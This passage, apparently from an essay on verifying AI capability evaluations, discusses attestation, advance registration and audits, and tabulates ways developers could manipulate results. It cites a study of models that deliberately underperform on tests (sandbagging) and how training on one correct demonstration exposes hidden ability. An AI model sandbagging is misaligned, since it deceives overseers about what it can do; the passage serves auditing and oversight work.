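Cryptography is similarly limited in verifying whether an evaluation elicited a model's full ability. An attestation can show that the developer gave the model a budget of 10 million tokens, but someone has to test whether the model would have done better with 100 million, or with better prompts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that, in an experiment with models that deliberately underperformed, better prompts didn't reliably reveal their full ability, but training them on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently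 did. The same training sometimes also improved honest models, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been holding back. It does show that the original score was too low to use as an estimate of what the model can do.

A developer's interpretation of the results is even harder to verify by technical means. Registration helps if the developer commits in advance to a rule such as "a score above 60% means the model has reached the threshold". If it commits only to judging whether the model's help is "meaningful", it could reach almost any conclusion and the hash would still prove that it had followed its plan.

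| Manipulation | Methods that could detect it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a test because of its result | Advance registration, with every plan revealed later; tests chosen by an outside evaluator | A weak test that the developer chose before it had any results, or a trial run before registration |
| Omitting a run | Tamper-evident logs with random checks; accounting for computing power; an outside evaluator's count of its own tests | A small test that the developer never logged |
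| Testing a different model | Hashes of the weights; statistical comparison of answers; attestation of both the test and the public service | A very similar version, if the auditor can compare only answers |
| Weak elicitation | Registration and attestation of the tools and budget; a second test by people who try harder | An ability that neither team manages to bring out |
| Favourable interpretation | A numerical decision rule, registered in advance; expert review of all the results | A convenient reading of a threshold that has no number |
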